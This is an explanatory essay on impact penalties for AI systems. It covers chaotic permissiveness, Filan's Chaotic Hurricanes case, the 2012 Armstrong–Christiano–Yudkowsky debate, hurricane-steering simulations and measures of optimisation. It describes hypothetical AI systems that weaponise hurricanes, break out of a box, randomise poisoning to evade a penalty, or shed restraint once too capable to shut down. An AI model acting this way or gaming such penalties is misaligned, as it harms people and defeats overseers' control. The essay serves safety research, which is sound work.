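# Penalising heavy optimisation in impact measures for AI systems

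## Impact penalties and the hurricane problem

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI system's task score when the system changes the world, to discourage effects that nobody asked for. The task score, written U, is the number that the designer builds the system to maximise. Researchers also discuss this idea as "low-impact AI", "avoiding side effects" and "impact regularisation", though the last name also covers methods that restrain a system without a separate penalty term.

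Most impact penalties are based on the size of a change, which causes problems in chaotic systems such as the weather, where tiny differences soon grow into large ones. Switching on a fan and aiming a hurricane at a city will both eventually displace nearly every molecule in the atmosphere, so a penalty on size is the same for both. One proposed repair bases the penalty on how much optimisation the AI system applied, meaning how strongly it selected among possible plans to reach a particular result. On this view, an outcome that would almost never occur without selection is a warning sign, possibly of manipulation or trickery, even when the total change looks ordinary.

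### What a task score leaves out

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides what a designer has to specify into a task part and an environment part. The task part is comparatively easy because the designer is building the system for a particular problem and has thought about it. The environment part has to cover everything else that could go wrong, and the designer will almost certainly miss something. Lindner and colleagues compare this with the frame problem of early AI research, where a full description of an action has to include what it leaves unchanged as well as what it changes.

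An omission from U matters more as the system gets better at optimising. A strong optimiser searches through many plans. The plan with the highest task score may be one that the designer never pictured, and it may severely damage something that U leaves out, because that damage does not lower the score.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against relying on a list of forbidden effects. Deciding which changes are bad means drawing on human values, which are complicated, and any list will have gaps that start to matter once the system gains the power to affect things nobody thought to include. The instruction "change as little as possible" looks simpler. It might be simple enough to write down formally, or to teach with a manageable amount of training, and it would also protect anything the designer forgot to list.

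The size of a change is only a rough proxy for its harm. Lindner and colleagues, drawing on Rohin Shah and his co-authors, give one reason to penalise large changes: people have already arranged most of their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large, arbitrary disturbance will probably make things worse. But curing a common disease would also be a large change, and a penalty on size would count against it. The discussion post *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* gives the penalty the narrower purpose of preventing catastrophic actions. It also points out that an impact measure could help under several different frameworks, so some critics may be faulting it for not doing something its supporters never intended it to do.

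### The form of the penalty

In its general form, the system picks the plan π with the highest value of

U(π) − λ · I(π)

Here I(π) is the impact of the plan, and the penalty weight λ sets how much task score one unit of impact cancels. The designer has to measure impact against a baseline course of events, often what would happen if the system did nothing. If the designer can measure the distance between two outcomes, I(π) can be the expected distance between the outcome of the plan and the outcome of doing nothing.

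In the usual example, a robot has to get from one corner of a room to the opposite corner, and a vase stands in its direct path. Going around the vase takes slightly longer than walking straight and knocking it over. The task score rewards only efficiency, so without a penalty the robot breaks the vase.

In an invented example, the straight route has a task score of 10 and an impact of 5, mostly from the broken vase. The detour has a task score of 9 and an impact of 1, because the robot still ends up in a different corner. Doing nothing scores 0 on both. The net values are then 10 − 5λ, 9 − λ and 0. The detour beats the straight route when λ is above 0.25 and beats doing nothing when λ is below 9, so any weight between those values gives the behaviour the designer wanted, even though U has no term for vases.

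If the weight is below that range, the robot walks through the vase, and if it is above, the robot never sets out. Yudkowsky recalled a more extreme version of the second failure, involving a penalty someone had proposed on a whiteboard. The penalty was a fraction whose denominator could come close to zero in some imaginable worlds, so an agent would have spent all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties. To avoid this, the penalty for an unlikely disaster must not grow faster than the disaster's probability falls.

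The baseline needs to be chosen as carefully as the penalty's weight. If the baseline is the state of the world when the system starts, changes that other people make count as deviations, and the system has a reason to stop them. Comparing with a world in which the system never acts removes that reason, but the system can then lower its penalty by completing its task and undoing the task's good effects. Researchers have also tried a "stepwise inaction" baseline, which at each step compares taking the next action with doing nothing from that moment on. This removes the incentive to undo finished work, but it can also discourage the system from preventing harm that its own earlier actions would otherwise cause.

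### What chaos does to the size of a change

All of these baselines assume that some plans change the world more than others. But if a designer defines impact as the number of variables the system affects, every possible act has the same, maximal impact, because every physical event has some effect on every later event within its reach. Moving a thumb, for example, very slightly alters the gravitational pull on atoms at the far side of the galaxy.

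Measuring distance instead of counting variables solves the thumb problem, because a negligible shift adds a negligible amount, but it doesn't solve the problem of weather, where small differences grow. If two copies of the atmosphere differ only in that a cooling pump is running in one of them, the difference at first is a little warm air beside a building. It grows until it affects which storms form, and eventually the weather in the two copies is no more alike than the weather on the same date in two different years. The difference then stops growing, because the copies are about as far apart as two unrelated states of the weather usually are, a distance we can call M. A different pump, or a butterfly, would have led to roughly the same M.

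Every plan that involves acting now has a value of about U(π) − λM. Subtracting the same amount from each of these plans does not change which is best, so the system picks the one with the highest task score, as it would with no penalty. Yudkowsky called this "chaotic permissiveness". The air molecules will end up somewhere else whatever the system does, so the penalty gives it no reason not to move them in a useful way, such as by making lightning strike a chosen target.

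Doing nothing is the exception, because its impact is zero under an inaction baseline. This makes the problem worse. In the vase example, suppose M is 1,000 and is added to the impact of both routes across the room. The detour still beats the straight route only when λ is above 0.25, but it now beats doing nothing only when λ is below about 0.009. No weight meets both conditions, so atmospheric chaos leaves the penalty unable to make the robot cross the room without breaking the vase.

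A designer can fix this part of the problem by measuring impact against a world in which nobody ever switched the system on. Even an idle machine gives off heat and disturbs the air, so doing nothing also has an impact of about M. The constant then cancels when plans are compared, and the penalty protects the vase again. But the penalty still does not discourage the system from using the weather as a tool, because a plan that does so has no higher penalty than one that disturbs the weather incidentally.

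This fault can stay hidden for a long time. Early in development, a system may have a crude causal model in which its actions affect only a few nearby objects. Measured impact then differs between plans, so the system prefers plans with few side effects. Later the system may acquire a better model, in which each of its actions influences everything in its future. The measured impact of every plan then approaches the maximum and the restraint disappears, even though the penalty has not changed. Yudkowsky described this as a "treacherous context change" and noted that it might come only after the system had become too intelligent for people to shut down. Good behaviour in a small test environment is therefore weak evidence that the penalty will keep working.

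Chaos can also give an AI a reason to interfere more, even though the penalty is meant to keep its impact small. An AI that expects to carry out many tasks could build a weather-control system during the first one. The initial disturbance would incur no greater penalty than any other, and later penalties would stay low because the AI's actions would no longer upset the weather.

The problem also affects more modest uses of the measure. Yudkowsky suggested that even if nobody can tell a system to minimise impact, a sound measure could rank a plan's effects by size, so that human operators could ask about the biggest ones before approving the plan. If the measure assigns the same enormous size to every effect on the weather, the ranking will not help them find the storm that matters.

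### The Chaotic Hurricanes case

Daniel Filan turned the problem into a test case called Chaotic Hurricanes, which he presented as his own interpretation of an example from Yudkowsky's discussion. It was part of a collection of test cases for impact measures that he published in February 2019, when he was a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group in Berkeley (CHAI, *Daniel Filan Publishes Blog Post on Impact Measures*, 2019). Each case describes a situation, a set of options and the choice that a good method should produce.

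In this case a system has the task of cooling a data centre on Earth. Almost anything it does will disturb the atmosphere, causing hurricanes in some places and preventing others that would have formed without it. The total number of hurricanes stays roughly constant. The system has three options:

- do nothing
- cool the data centre normally, which produces some hurricanes that strike uninhabited land of little economic value
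- engulf the industrial nations in hurricanes, so that they can no longer emit the greenhouse gases that warm the planet and make the data centre harder to cool

The third plan leaves the data centre itself mostly unharmed, and it does not raise the number of hurricanes. The desired choice is to cool the data centre normally.

The table shows what happens when a designer measures impact by the movement of air. The scores and impact figures are illustrative and not part of Filan's case.

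| Plan | Task score | Impact on air molecules | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cool normally | 9 | 1,000 | 9 − 1,000λ |
| Aim hurricanes at industrial nations | 10 | 1,000 | 10 − 1,000λ |

Aiming the hurricanes at the industrial nations scores better than normal cooling at every value of the penalty weight λ. The system does this if λ is below 0.01 and does nothing if λ is above 0.01. Changing λ cannot make it choose normal cooling, the plan the designer wants, because the impact measure gives both plans the same number.

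A coarser measure does not solve the problem either. If the designer counts hurricanes instead of tracking molecules, the count is roughly the same under all three plans, so the penalty is near zero for each and the system again chooses the plan with the highest task score. If the designer records where each hurricane makes landfall, normal cooling has a large measured impact because it also changes where hurricanes land. Filan requires a method to distinguish normal cooling from both doing nothing and deliberate targeting, which these measures fail to do.

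The case is simplified, because real hurricanes also hit inhabited land. An unplanned shift in the weather could by bad luck carry one into a town it would otherwise have missed, but it could just as easily spare a town. The third plan is objectionable because the system chose it for the damage it would do.

### Describing the world in variables that matter

One remedy is to compute the penalty on a different description of the world. For a companion case, in which the harmful option is to bring on an ice age, Filan suggested tracking the average momentum of molecules over a region instead of the momentum of each molecule. Ordinary disturbances barely change long-run averages, while an ice age changes them a great deal. The hurricane case could be handled similarly, with a measure built on the features people use to describe the world. If the measure tracked deaths, ruined buildings and lost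 industry, normal cooling would have almost no impact in Filan's case, and the attack on the industrial nations would have a very large one.

This works to the extent that the designer chooses the right variables. But an impact penalty was attractive because it would spare the designer from listing everything people care about, and choosing the variables requires such a list. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about attempts to exempt a task's acceptable consequences, because separating "okay" changes from "bad" ones gives up the simplicity that made low impact appealing. A contributor to the discussion thread *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* objects more broadly that splitting a problem in two is progress only if neither part depends on the other. The contributor doubts that anyone can solve impact separately from alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue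 what people want. That objection applies here because the penalty works only as well as the designer's account of what matters.

One proposal is for the system to learn to predict which changes a person would call problematic, instead of being given a definition. It would use the size of a change as a clue. If one big change in a hundred is important, a learner that can recognise big changes should do at least as well as one that gives every big change a 1% chance of being important. Supporters point out that learning has a better record than writing definitions by hand.

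Its critics worry about false alarms. Suppose ten people check the system's plans and can together do 40 detailed checks and 400 quick ones a day. They would not reach a catastrophic effect that the system ranks thousandth on its list. Weather makes this worse because it can add any number of large but unimportant changes to the list. The critics also doubt that a learned idea of importance will hold up when the system considers plans stranger than those it was trained on.

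### Penalising the steering

The other remedy makes the penalty depend on how much optimisation went into the result. In the data-centre task, where hurricanes land is a side variable, a feature of the world that the task does not concern. A system that cools the building in the ordinary way would have picked the same plan wherever the hurricanes went, so their landfalls look like a chance draw from the usual range. Striking the industrial nations with hurricanes displaces the same amount of air, but the system has to search a huge number of slightly different actions for one of the few that would carry the storms there.

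A penalty could use that difference. Suppose one in a million ways of cooling the building would happen to send hurricanes into the industrial nations. The attack is then a narrow target, meaning a set of outcomes that would hardly ever occur without selection. If the penalty grows with the rarity of the target, it is large for the aimed hurricanes and small for the ordinary ones, and the constant M no longer matters.

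Every exact arrangement of hurricanes is rare, including the one that normal cooling produces, so rarity alone can't distinguish the attack. Its outcome is distinctive because it belongs to a small group of outcomes that all serve the same end, in this case a higher task score. A measure of optimisation therefore has to be based on the share of possible outcomes that would have done at least as well by some standard, and the designer has to specify both the standard and the set of possible outcomes.

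If that can be done, the designer can notice steering without listing everything that matters. The measure does not need to specify that factories are valuable or that people live near them. If the system pushed a feature the designer forgot into an improbable state because doing so raised its score, the selection could show up in the same way. Filan had a related worry about another of his cases, in which a cook's choice of breakfast decides an election. He suspected that a system free to settle many such close calls could put too much selection pressure on important features of the world.

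Yudkowsky considered a similar test based on which consequences are typical. Most ways of painting a car pink lead the owner to notice the new colour, and few involve paint that copies itself and spreads. That difference might separate acceptable consequences from dangerous ones without appealing to human values. He doubted that this was the whole answer, because someone would have to specify the measure under which "most" ways of painting a car are harmless, and because the typical result is sometimes not good enough. For example, people who ask a machine to shut down a nuclear plant want it to take more care over radioactivity than is typical.

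Keeping a data centre at the right temperature all summer also takes optimisation, because the outcome is improbable and the system reaches it by selecting good plans over bad ones. A penalty on all optimisation would discourage cooling the building as well as steering hurricanes. The penalty must therefore apply only to excess optimisation, which is optimisation beyond what the task requires when the system does it in the intended way. The system's forecasting ability also matters, since it cannot choose where to send a hurricane if it cannot predict where the hurricane will go.

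## Disturbing the weather and steering it

A system can disturb the weather without knowing anything about it, but to steer a storm it has to predict where each of its options would send the storm. In 2012 a group of AI researchers argued over whether an impact penalty could use this difference. Recent simulations of hurricanes, and of much simpler model atmospheres, give some idea of how much knowledge steering needs and how little force it takes.

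### The sneeze and the hurricane

The argument took place in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's 2012 post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, which asked for help turning "reduced impact" into a formula. Armstrong proposed comparing two futures. In one, an AI system's source code passes along a wire and the system starts work. In the other, a rare random event erases the code on the way. The penalty grows with the difference between the probabilities of various kinds of world in the two futures. Because no world with the system in it exactly matches a world without it, Armstrong used coarse-graining, which here means grouping worlds by a huge number of measurements, such as each country's GDP and the volume of sewage in each city.

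Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such a penalty would push a powerful system into a huge intervention. He argued that the system's mere existence would change the world through butterfly effects, so it would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to force the world back onto the path it would otherwise have taken. Paul Christiano, who had helped Armstrong with the post, replied that the task score could be limited to between 0 and 1. A system that could avoid any penalty by doing nothing would then never accept a penalty above 1, so the designer would only have to ensure that nanotechnology on that scale reliably incurs a penalty above 1.

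Yudkowsky answered with a story about an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Someone asks it whether a certain computer program ever halts. It answers yes, and seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida itself, imitating a hurricane as closely as it can.

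Christiano replied that the penalty depends on what the system believes when it chooses. The sneeze may be one of the causes that kept the hurricane away, but a vast number of other small causes matter just as much, and many of them are random. Unless the oracle can predict those, it should give the hurricane the same probability with the sneeze as without it. He suggested thinking of the hurricane as an XOR of a million events, at least one of them random. (An XOR of yes/no inputs is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1.)

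A commenter called wedrifid disagreed, arguing that the "background probability" of a hurricane exists only in people's ignorance of what will happen. In the story, as a matter of physics, the hurricane happens without the sneeze and doesn't happen with it.

The two claims are compatible. wedrifid was comparing what happens in two particular worlds, while Christiano was comparing what anyone could expect beforehand. A system can choose between plans only by what it expects them to do, so a penalty can use only Christiano's comparison. Such a penalty would leave the sneeze unpenalised only if the system is as ignorant as he assumed.

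### How much the system would have to know

The XOR makes it possible to calculate this. Flipping any one input always flips the result, so every input has the most influence possible. Suppose there are n independent inputs, each equal to 1 with probability 0.5 + e, so that an input is a fair coin toss when e is 0 and is certain to be 1 when e is 0.5.

With two inputs, the XOR is 1 when they differ, which has probability 2(0.5 + e)(0.5 − e), or 0.5 − 2e². The result is therefore 2e² away from an even chance. Each further input multiplies that distance by 2e, so after n inputs the bias left over is

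½ × (2e)ⁿ

The table gives the bias for inputs that an observer can guess correctly 60%, 90% or 99% of the time.

| Correct guesses per input | e | Bias with 10 inputs | With 100 inputs | With 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁷¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁷⁰⁰ |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.05 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻⁹⁸ |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Suppose a system can choose one extra input, the sneeze. Its best strategy is to predict the most likely result of the other inputs, then set its own input to produce the result it wants. Its chance of success is 0.5 plus the bias in the table. If it can guess each of 100 other inputs with 99% accuracy, it succeeds about 57% of the time. With 1,000 other inputs, the same accuracy is no better than tossing a coin. With a million, its error rate on each input would have to be one in a million to get back to 57%.

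If some inputs are easier to predict than others, each one multiplies the bias by its own value of 2e. A single fair coin multiplies it by zero, and then knowing all the other inputs is useless. Christiano said that learning one input is informative only to someone with nearly perfect information about nearly all the others. wedrifid replied that any information at all about each of the others is mathematically enough, which is correct because a product of non-zero numbers is never zero. Christiano answered that the product could be as small as 2 to the power of minus a billion, which is too small for any practical penalty to register.

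Christiano thought the argument would still hold for real hurricanes, which are not literally XORs, as long as they are sensitive enough to many different inputs. He also did not think it needed true randomness. In a fully deterministic world, he would rely on Yao's XOR lemma, which implies that if each input is somewhat hard for a limited computer to predict, the XOR of many of them is far harder to predict.

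AI Impacts, a research group, makes a related argument about stories in which an AI system takes over the world through a long chain of small causes. In one, the system says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, which eventually leads to factories capable of killing everyone. The chain would pass through something chaotic at several points, and AI Impacts argues that no intelligence could predict what happens beyond those points.

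### Effects that a capable system can foresee

Some small causes have large effects that can be predicted. wedrifid offered a second example, in which the oracle's answer about the computer program amounts to a proof of a theorem. The oracle can see that the theorem will lead to a discovery in applied physics, then to a new way of producing energy, and then to one of a few large changes in society. Refusing to answer might be even worse, because it would show people how important the answer was.

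Yudkowsky welcomed this example and gave his own, in which the answer predictably leads a researcher to break up with a partner and the oracle goes to great lengths to reunite them. One foreseeable effect of this kind is enough to revive his original objection. Random air currents don't hide the effect of a theorem on physics the way they hide the effect of a sneeze on a storm.

Christiano avoided the problem by making the penalty count only changes outside the box during the first hour. After thirty minutes, the operators destroy everything in the box except a register holding the answer. They read the answer only after the hour ends, so the penalty doesn't count its effects on society.

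Yudkowsky asked whether the impact measure added any safety to a system that already had a one-hour horizon, a short output and a computer that the operators destroy. Christiano described his version as a formal way of saying "stay in the box". He was very sceptical that it could prevent a malicious answer, and said he had kept arguing only to show that butterfly effects were not the problem people thought they were. The XOR calculation supports him on that point, but it is little help to a designer who wants the system to act in the world for months.

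Armstrong tried to use unpredictability by looking for measurements that respond chaotically to small disturbances but somewhat predictably to large ones. The system's estimates would then exclude accidental effects but still include the effects of an attempt to seize power. A stock market index might be unsuitable, because a successful AI project could move share prices in a predictable direction, and the penalty would then stop the system from doing anything. The index's volatility might be harder to predict. Armstrong admitted that finding enough suitable measurements was "a tall order".

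Armstrong returned to the problem with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015). They describe an AI system that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because the voter has apricots instead of biscuits, Alice beats Bob. They argue that this should not count as high impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung such a close election. They propose counting only the changes that someone could predict from knowing that the system had been switched on.

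They add that the system's own limitations make this easier. If it cannot predict a chaotic outcome, it will assign that outcome a similar probability whether it assumes it is switched on or off. The penalty then excludes small accidental effects but still includes large deliberate ones.

However, this advantage shrinks as the system gets better at forecasting. A system that could predict the voter's reaction would expect a large effect from the apricots, even if it was going to serve apricots anyway. In the Chaotic Hurricanes case, a system with excellent weather forecasts might know that ordinary cooling will send a storm to a particular island. A penalty on foreseeable effects would count that storm even if the system had not steered it.

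One of Armstrong and Levinstein's formulas penalises something closer to steering, though it has a serious gap. It divides possible worlds into cells according to a large set of measurements, and the penalty is the largest change in any cell's probability. With 40 independent yes/no measurements, each equally likely to come out either way, there are about a trillion cells, each with a probability of about one in a trillion. If the system forces one measurement to come out "yes", no cell's probability changes by more than about one in a trillion, so the penalty is negligible even if that measurement records whether humanity survives. If the system forces all 40, one cell becomes certain and the penalty is close to its maximum of 1.

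Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the formula could also work. For example, adding up the changes over all the cells would register the single forced measurement. They also consider comparing the shapes of the two probability distributions, because a powerful, unconstrained system would probably leave the future much more optimised than it would otherwise have been. But they warn that such a system might be able to produce a distribution with a similar shape that is concentrated on worlds that suit its goal.

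### Poison with unknown victims

A penalty on foreseeable effects also seems to permit some terrible plans. Suppose a system releases a poison that will kill 100 people in a city of a million, but cannot predict which 100. Each resident's risk of dying rises by one in 10,000. A penalty based on the largest change in any one person's risk would be tiny. The system would even have a reason to spread the poison at random, because choosing its victims would make their deaths predictable.

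The poison does differ from an ordinary disturbance of the weather, because it raises every resident's expected risk, whereas normal cooling shuffles hurricanes unpredictably and raises nobody's. The changes in risk across all residents sum to zero for the cooling and 100 expected deaths for the poison, so a penalty on that sum would distinguish them. A penalty on the number of deaths in the city would too. Both penalties work only if the designer remembered to measure deaths.

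An impact measure can detect the poison without singling out its victims if the system directly estimates how different the world will be with and without its activity. Armstrong rejected this approach in 2012 because of chaos. His penalty instead has the system estimate the probability of each outcome with and without its activity, then subtract one from the other.

Suppose one hurricane will strike one of 100 coastal districts, and each is equally likely whatever the system does. Under Armstrong's method, each district has a 1% chance in both futures, so the penalty is zero. Under the alternative, the system predicts that its activity will almost certainly change the hurricane's path, with a 99% chance of moving it to a different district. The penalty is close to its maximum, even though the system cannot predict where the hurricane will go. The alternative would penalise the poison, since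 the system can predict that some people will die who would otherwise have lived, but it would also penalise every ordinary action.

### Turning Hurricane Fiona towards the coast

In an XOR, a random flip has as much effect as a deliberate one. Hakim and Agrawal (2026) found that the atmosphere behaves differently over a few days. In *Gray Swan Factory*, they looked for small changes in the weather that would turn an ordinary hurricane into a disaster. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic in September 2022 and made landfall in Nova Scotia. They searched for a change on 22 September that would have made Fiona turn west two days later, much as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, when it took an unusual turn to the west and devastated part of the East Coast of the United States.

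They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines standard equations for the motion of the air with corrections learned from past weather. A computer can calculate how each number in the model's starting state affects the forecast. This allows a search by gradient descent, which runs a forecast, works out which small adjustments to the starting state would bring the result closer to the target, makes them, and repeats. The search ran for 1,000 steps and tried to minimise the sum of three costs:

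- the gap between the forecast and a target of very low pressure at a point near Sandy's landfall
- the size of the change to the starting state
- the amount of change in the first hour of the forecast, which kept noise from building up

Within the first 200 steps, the simulated storm moved from Nova Scotia to the mid-Atlantic coast. The remaining steps mostly made it stronger. Lower central pressure means a more intense storm, and the pressure fell to 919 hectopascals, compared with 976 in the unaltered forecast and 940 for Sandy.

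The second cost works like an impact penalty on the size of a disturbance. With five times the weight on this cost, the search still produced a storm about as strong as Sandy, and with ten times the weight it produced one of 950 hPa. The search could keep its changes small because it found places where they had a large effect. Most of the useful changes were in the atmosphere outside the hurricane, especially in a trough in the jet stream that later merged with the storm. When Hakim and Agrawal allowed changes only in and near the hurricane, the main effect was to slow its movement north.

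They also ran 1,000 forecasts with random changes of a similar average size. None of these storms came close to the steered one in position or strength, and they differed mostly in how far they had travelled along the usual track. The comparison is imperfect because the random changes affected only temperature, whereas the search could also adjust the winds. Zero successes in 1,000 attempts is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, so the experiment does not establish exactly how rare the outcome is. It does show that the size of a push is a poor sign of steering, because random changes of about the same size left Fiona near its usual track, while the chosen change sent it to another coast.

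Timing also mattered. When the search began only 12 hours before the target time, it could no longer redirect Fiona and instead produced a separate storm near the coast. Starting two days ahead left enough time for a small change to grow while the model could still predict its effect. Hakim and Agrawal applied the same method to four other Atlantic hurricanes, over periods of two to four days, and each time produced a storm near the target with a lower pressure than Sandy's.

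None of this shows that anyone could steer a real hurricane. The search changed temperatures and winds across the model's starting state at once, which no known machine could do. The model's grid squares were 2.8 degrees across, roughly 300 kilometres at the equator, and too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. Even the unaltered forecast badly underestimated the strength of Fiona, whose real pressure was about 930 to 935 hPa. Finer versions of NeuralGCM gave similar results from the same altered starting state, but Hakim and Agrawal have not yet tested that state in a detailed conventional model.

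The search also had the advantage of exact information about the simulated atmosphere. Someone trying to steer a real storm would have imperfect measurements and an imperfect model, and other disturbances would keep arriving. The 1,000 random forecasts started from that day's ordinary weather, so they do not show how easily a small error would spoil the altered version. Hakim and Agrawal also stress that their method gives no probability for the storms it finds. The altered trough was about as cold as the record low over coastal Virginia for that date, so this route to the coast may be very unusual.

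### Steering with repeated nudges

The Fiona search made a single change and then let the weather run, but a system that keeps monitoring the weather can make further corrections. Liu, Huang and Lall (2026), in *Targeted adaptive chaos control of regimes and eddy strength*, tested this on two models by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, each of which reduces part of the atmosphere's behaviour to three equations.

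The Lorenz 63 model represents convection. Its state travels around one of two loops and switches between them at irregular times. Liu and colleagues wanted to keep it on one loop. At each step, their program calculated how quickly nearby states were moving apart. If the rate was above a threshold, the program searched for the weakest set of pushes that would keep the state within chosen limits over the next ten steps. The researchers added random noise so that the program could not rely on perfect predictions.

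The state stayed on one wing for all 2,000 steps, and the program intervened at only 201 of them. The square of the size of a push was nearly always below 0.03% of the square of the size of the model's state, a ratio that doesn't translate into the power needed to move real air. In the Lorenz 84 model, which represents the jet stream and the large eddies around it, the aim was to stop the eddies from growing too strong. This took pushes of less than 2% by the same measure for most of the run, with occasional peaks.

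Good timing saved energy. When Liu and colleagues triggered the same program by the state's position alone, ignoring its instability, it used more energy and performed worse. The program also had trouble when the state started near the boundary between the two wings, because the early pushes it needed were sometimes larger than its limits allowed. Its energy use exceeded 0.5% until the state had settled near one wing.

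Repeated control weakens the XOR argument, which assumes that the system chooses one input without knowing how the others will turn out. Whoever sets the last input after seeing all the rest controls the result completely. A system that keeps observing is partway to that position, because it sees the effect of earlier disturbances before choosing its next one and only has to predict a short time ahead. AI Impacts' argument therefore applies best to a plan that a system starts and then leaves alone. A system that runs a data centre all summer and receives weather reports could, in principle, keep making corrections, though nothing in these experiments suggests that its waste heat would give it enough influence over a storm.

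The Lorenz models are also far easier to control than the atmosphere. They have three variables, and the program could read and change all of them directly. A real controller would have to reconstruct the state of the atmosphere from scattered observations, a step that Liu and colleagues left out. It would also need to decide where on Earth to intervene and have some physical means of doing so. Liu and colleagues call their models highly idealised and their plans for controlling real weather "thought experiments".

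## Measuring optimisation from behaviour

A penalty on optimisation needs a number for how much optimisation a system applied. Behavioural measures take this number from what the system does and what happens as a result, without looking at how the system works inside. To use one, a designer has to choose:

- a reference distribution, which is the spread of plans or outcomes expected without selection for the target
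- a target, which is the result the system may have selected for
- a formula that compares what happened with the reference distribution

Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, writes in *Defining optimization* that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, although people tend to feel they know one when they see it.

### Bits of optimisation

The simplest formula comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. It takes an outcome x, finds the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high in the system's order of preference, and converts that share to bits:

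bits = −log₂ γ(outcomes at least as good as x)

Here γ is the reference distribution. Yudkowsky allowed any measure over the possible outcomes, including a simple count. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) suggests using the probabilities the designer would expect if the system did nothing or took some default action. Each additional bit halves the chance of doing at least as well by default. For example, if there are eight equally likely outcomes and the system achieves the second best, that chance is one in four, so the result is 2 bits.

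To use the formula, a designer must know the order of preference and the reference distribution. The number of bits measures how surprising the outcome would be to someone who believed that no optimiser was present, which is why Yudkowsky treated a high number as evidence of one. A commenter on the essay objected that this repeats a known fault of p-values. If any optimiser present would have achieved at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 attempts.

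The formula also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have task scores of 0, 3 and 4. A plan that always produces the middle outcome scores 3 and gets 0.58 bits. A plan that produces the best and worst outcomes equally often has a lower average score, 2, but a higher average number of bits, 0.79.

A version in Yudkowsky's essay avoids this fault by ranking plans instead of outcomes. It measures the share of all possible plans whose expected score is at least as high as the chosen plan's. This version suits an impact penalty better, because a system has to compare penalties before it acts, and because a lucky result does not add to the total.

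Other commenters complained that the formula leaves out effort, such as the number of plans a system tried. In the discussion of Armstrong's 2012 post *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant replied that resources such as computing time and memory already count implicitly. Either way, the number of bits is the same whether a system found its plan by insight or by trying a million options.

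### Two families of measure

In this illustration with invented numbers, a system has to cool a data centre and is scored from 0 to 1. One plan in 8 cools the building and scores 0.90, and the rest score 0. One plan in 2²⁰, about one in a million, steers hurricanes into the industrial nations. Steering is independent of cooling, so one plan in 2²³ does both and scores 0.95 instead of 0.90.

One family of measures uses the task score as the target. One plan in 8 scores at least 0.90, so ordinary cooling takes 3 bits of optimisation. Only one plan in 2²³ scores at least 0.95, so cooling with steering takes 23 bits. If the designer accepts 3 bits as what the task requires, the excess is 20 bits, which lets the designer detect the steering with a measure that doesn't refer to hurricanes.

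However, the same measure does not distinguish steering from skill. Suppose that no plan steers hurricanes, but one in 2²⁰ has an unusual arrangement of fans that also raises the score of a cooled building to 0.95. This harmless improvement takes 23 bits too, so it receives the same penalty.

The measure can also fail to flag plans that steer hurricanes. Suppose these plans are still available, but one plan in 1,024 reaches a score of 0.95 with better fans. The share of plans scoring at least 0.95 is now about one in 1,024, so all of those plans take 10 bits, including the hurricane plans. The hurricane plans are as rare and as harmful as before, but their penalty is lower because there is now an easier way to reach the same score.

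The other family measures optimisation of side variables. If the designer measures whether hurricanes strike the industrial nations, ordinary cooling takes about 0 bits, because almost every plan does as well. Steering the hurricanes takes 20 bits, whether or not the system also cools, and rearranging the fans takes none. This separates the three plans correctly, but only because the designer thought to measure hurricanes. If the system had raised its score by causing a drought, the same measure would give about 0 bits.

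If the designer lists many side variables, some will take unusual values by chance. Yudkowsky described a similar problem with 30 coin tosses, where any sequence can look like a narrow target to someone who picks the target afterwards. His answer was to count the length of the goal's description, so that supposing an optimiser exists is worthwhile only if stating its goal and power shortens the whole description of what happened.

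The correction is simple when the list of targets is fixed in advance. If a designer checks 1,024 targets, the chance that at least one reaches 20 bits without steering is at most 1,024 in 2²⁰, or one in 1,024. Subtracting 10 bits from the highest result allows for this. Doubling the list adds only one bit to the correction, so a designer can use a long list. The main difficulty is thinking of the entries.

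### Changing the reference distribution

All of these totals depend on γ. The table shows what happens to the illustration when only the reference distribution changes.

| Reference distribution | Cooling, by task score | Cooling and steering, by task score | Steering, by side variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 1 plan in 8 cools, 1 in 2²⁰ steers | 3 bits | 23 bits | 20 bits |
| Random commands: only 1 plan in 1,024 cools | 10 | 30 | 20 |
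| Skilled operators' plans: every plan cools | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Each steering plan appears 1,024 times | 3 | 13 | 10 |
| Half of all plans steer | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Changing how rare cooling is moves both task-score totals by the same amount, so the excess stays at 20 bits. A designer who subtracts the total for ordinary cooling therefore doesn't need to know exactly how hard cooling is. But the excess depends entirely on how common steering is in the reference distribution. In the fourth row, the designer has described the steering plans in more detail, so that each one counts as 1,024 separate plans, although the world is the same. Giving every plan the same weight is therefore not a neutral choice.

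The last row could arise if a designer learned the reference distribution from the records of a system that was already steering hurricanes. Steering would then look ordinary, so the penalty would almost disappear.

Yudkowsky noted that people judge solutions against what they find obvious, so a solution that would be very hard for a chimpanzee to find may seem to a person to involve no optimisation at all. A competent reference planner helps because ordinary cooling then incurs almost no penalty. But if the planner can forecast the weather and does not avoid steering it, the penalty for steering it falls too.

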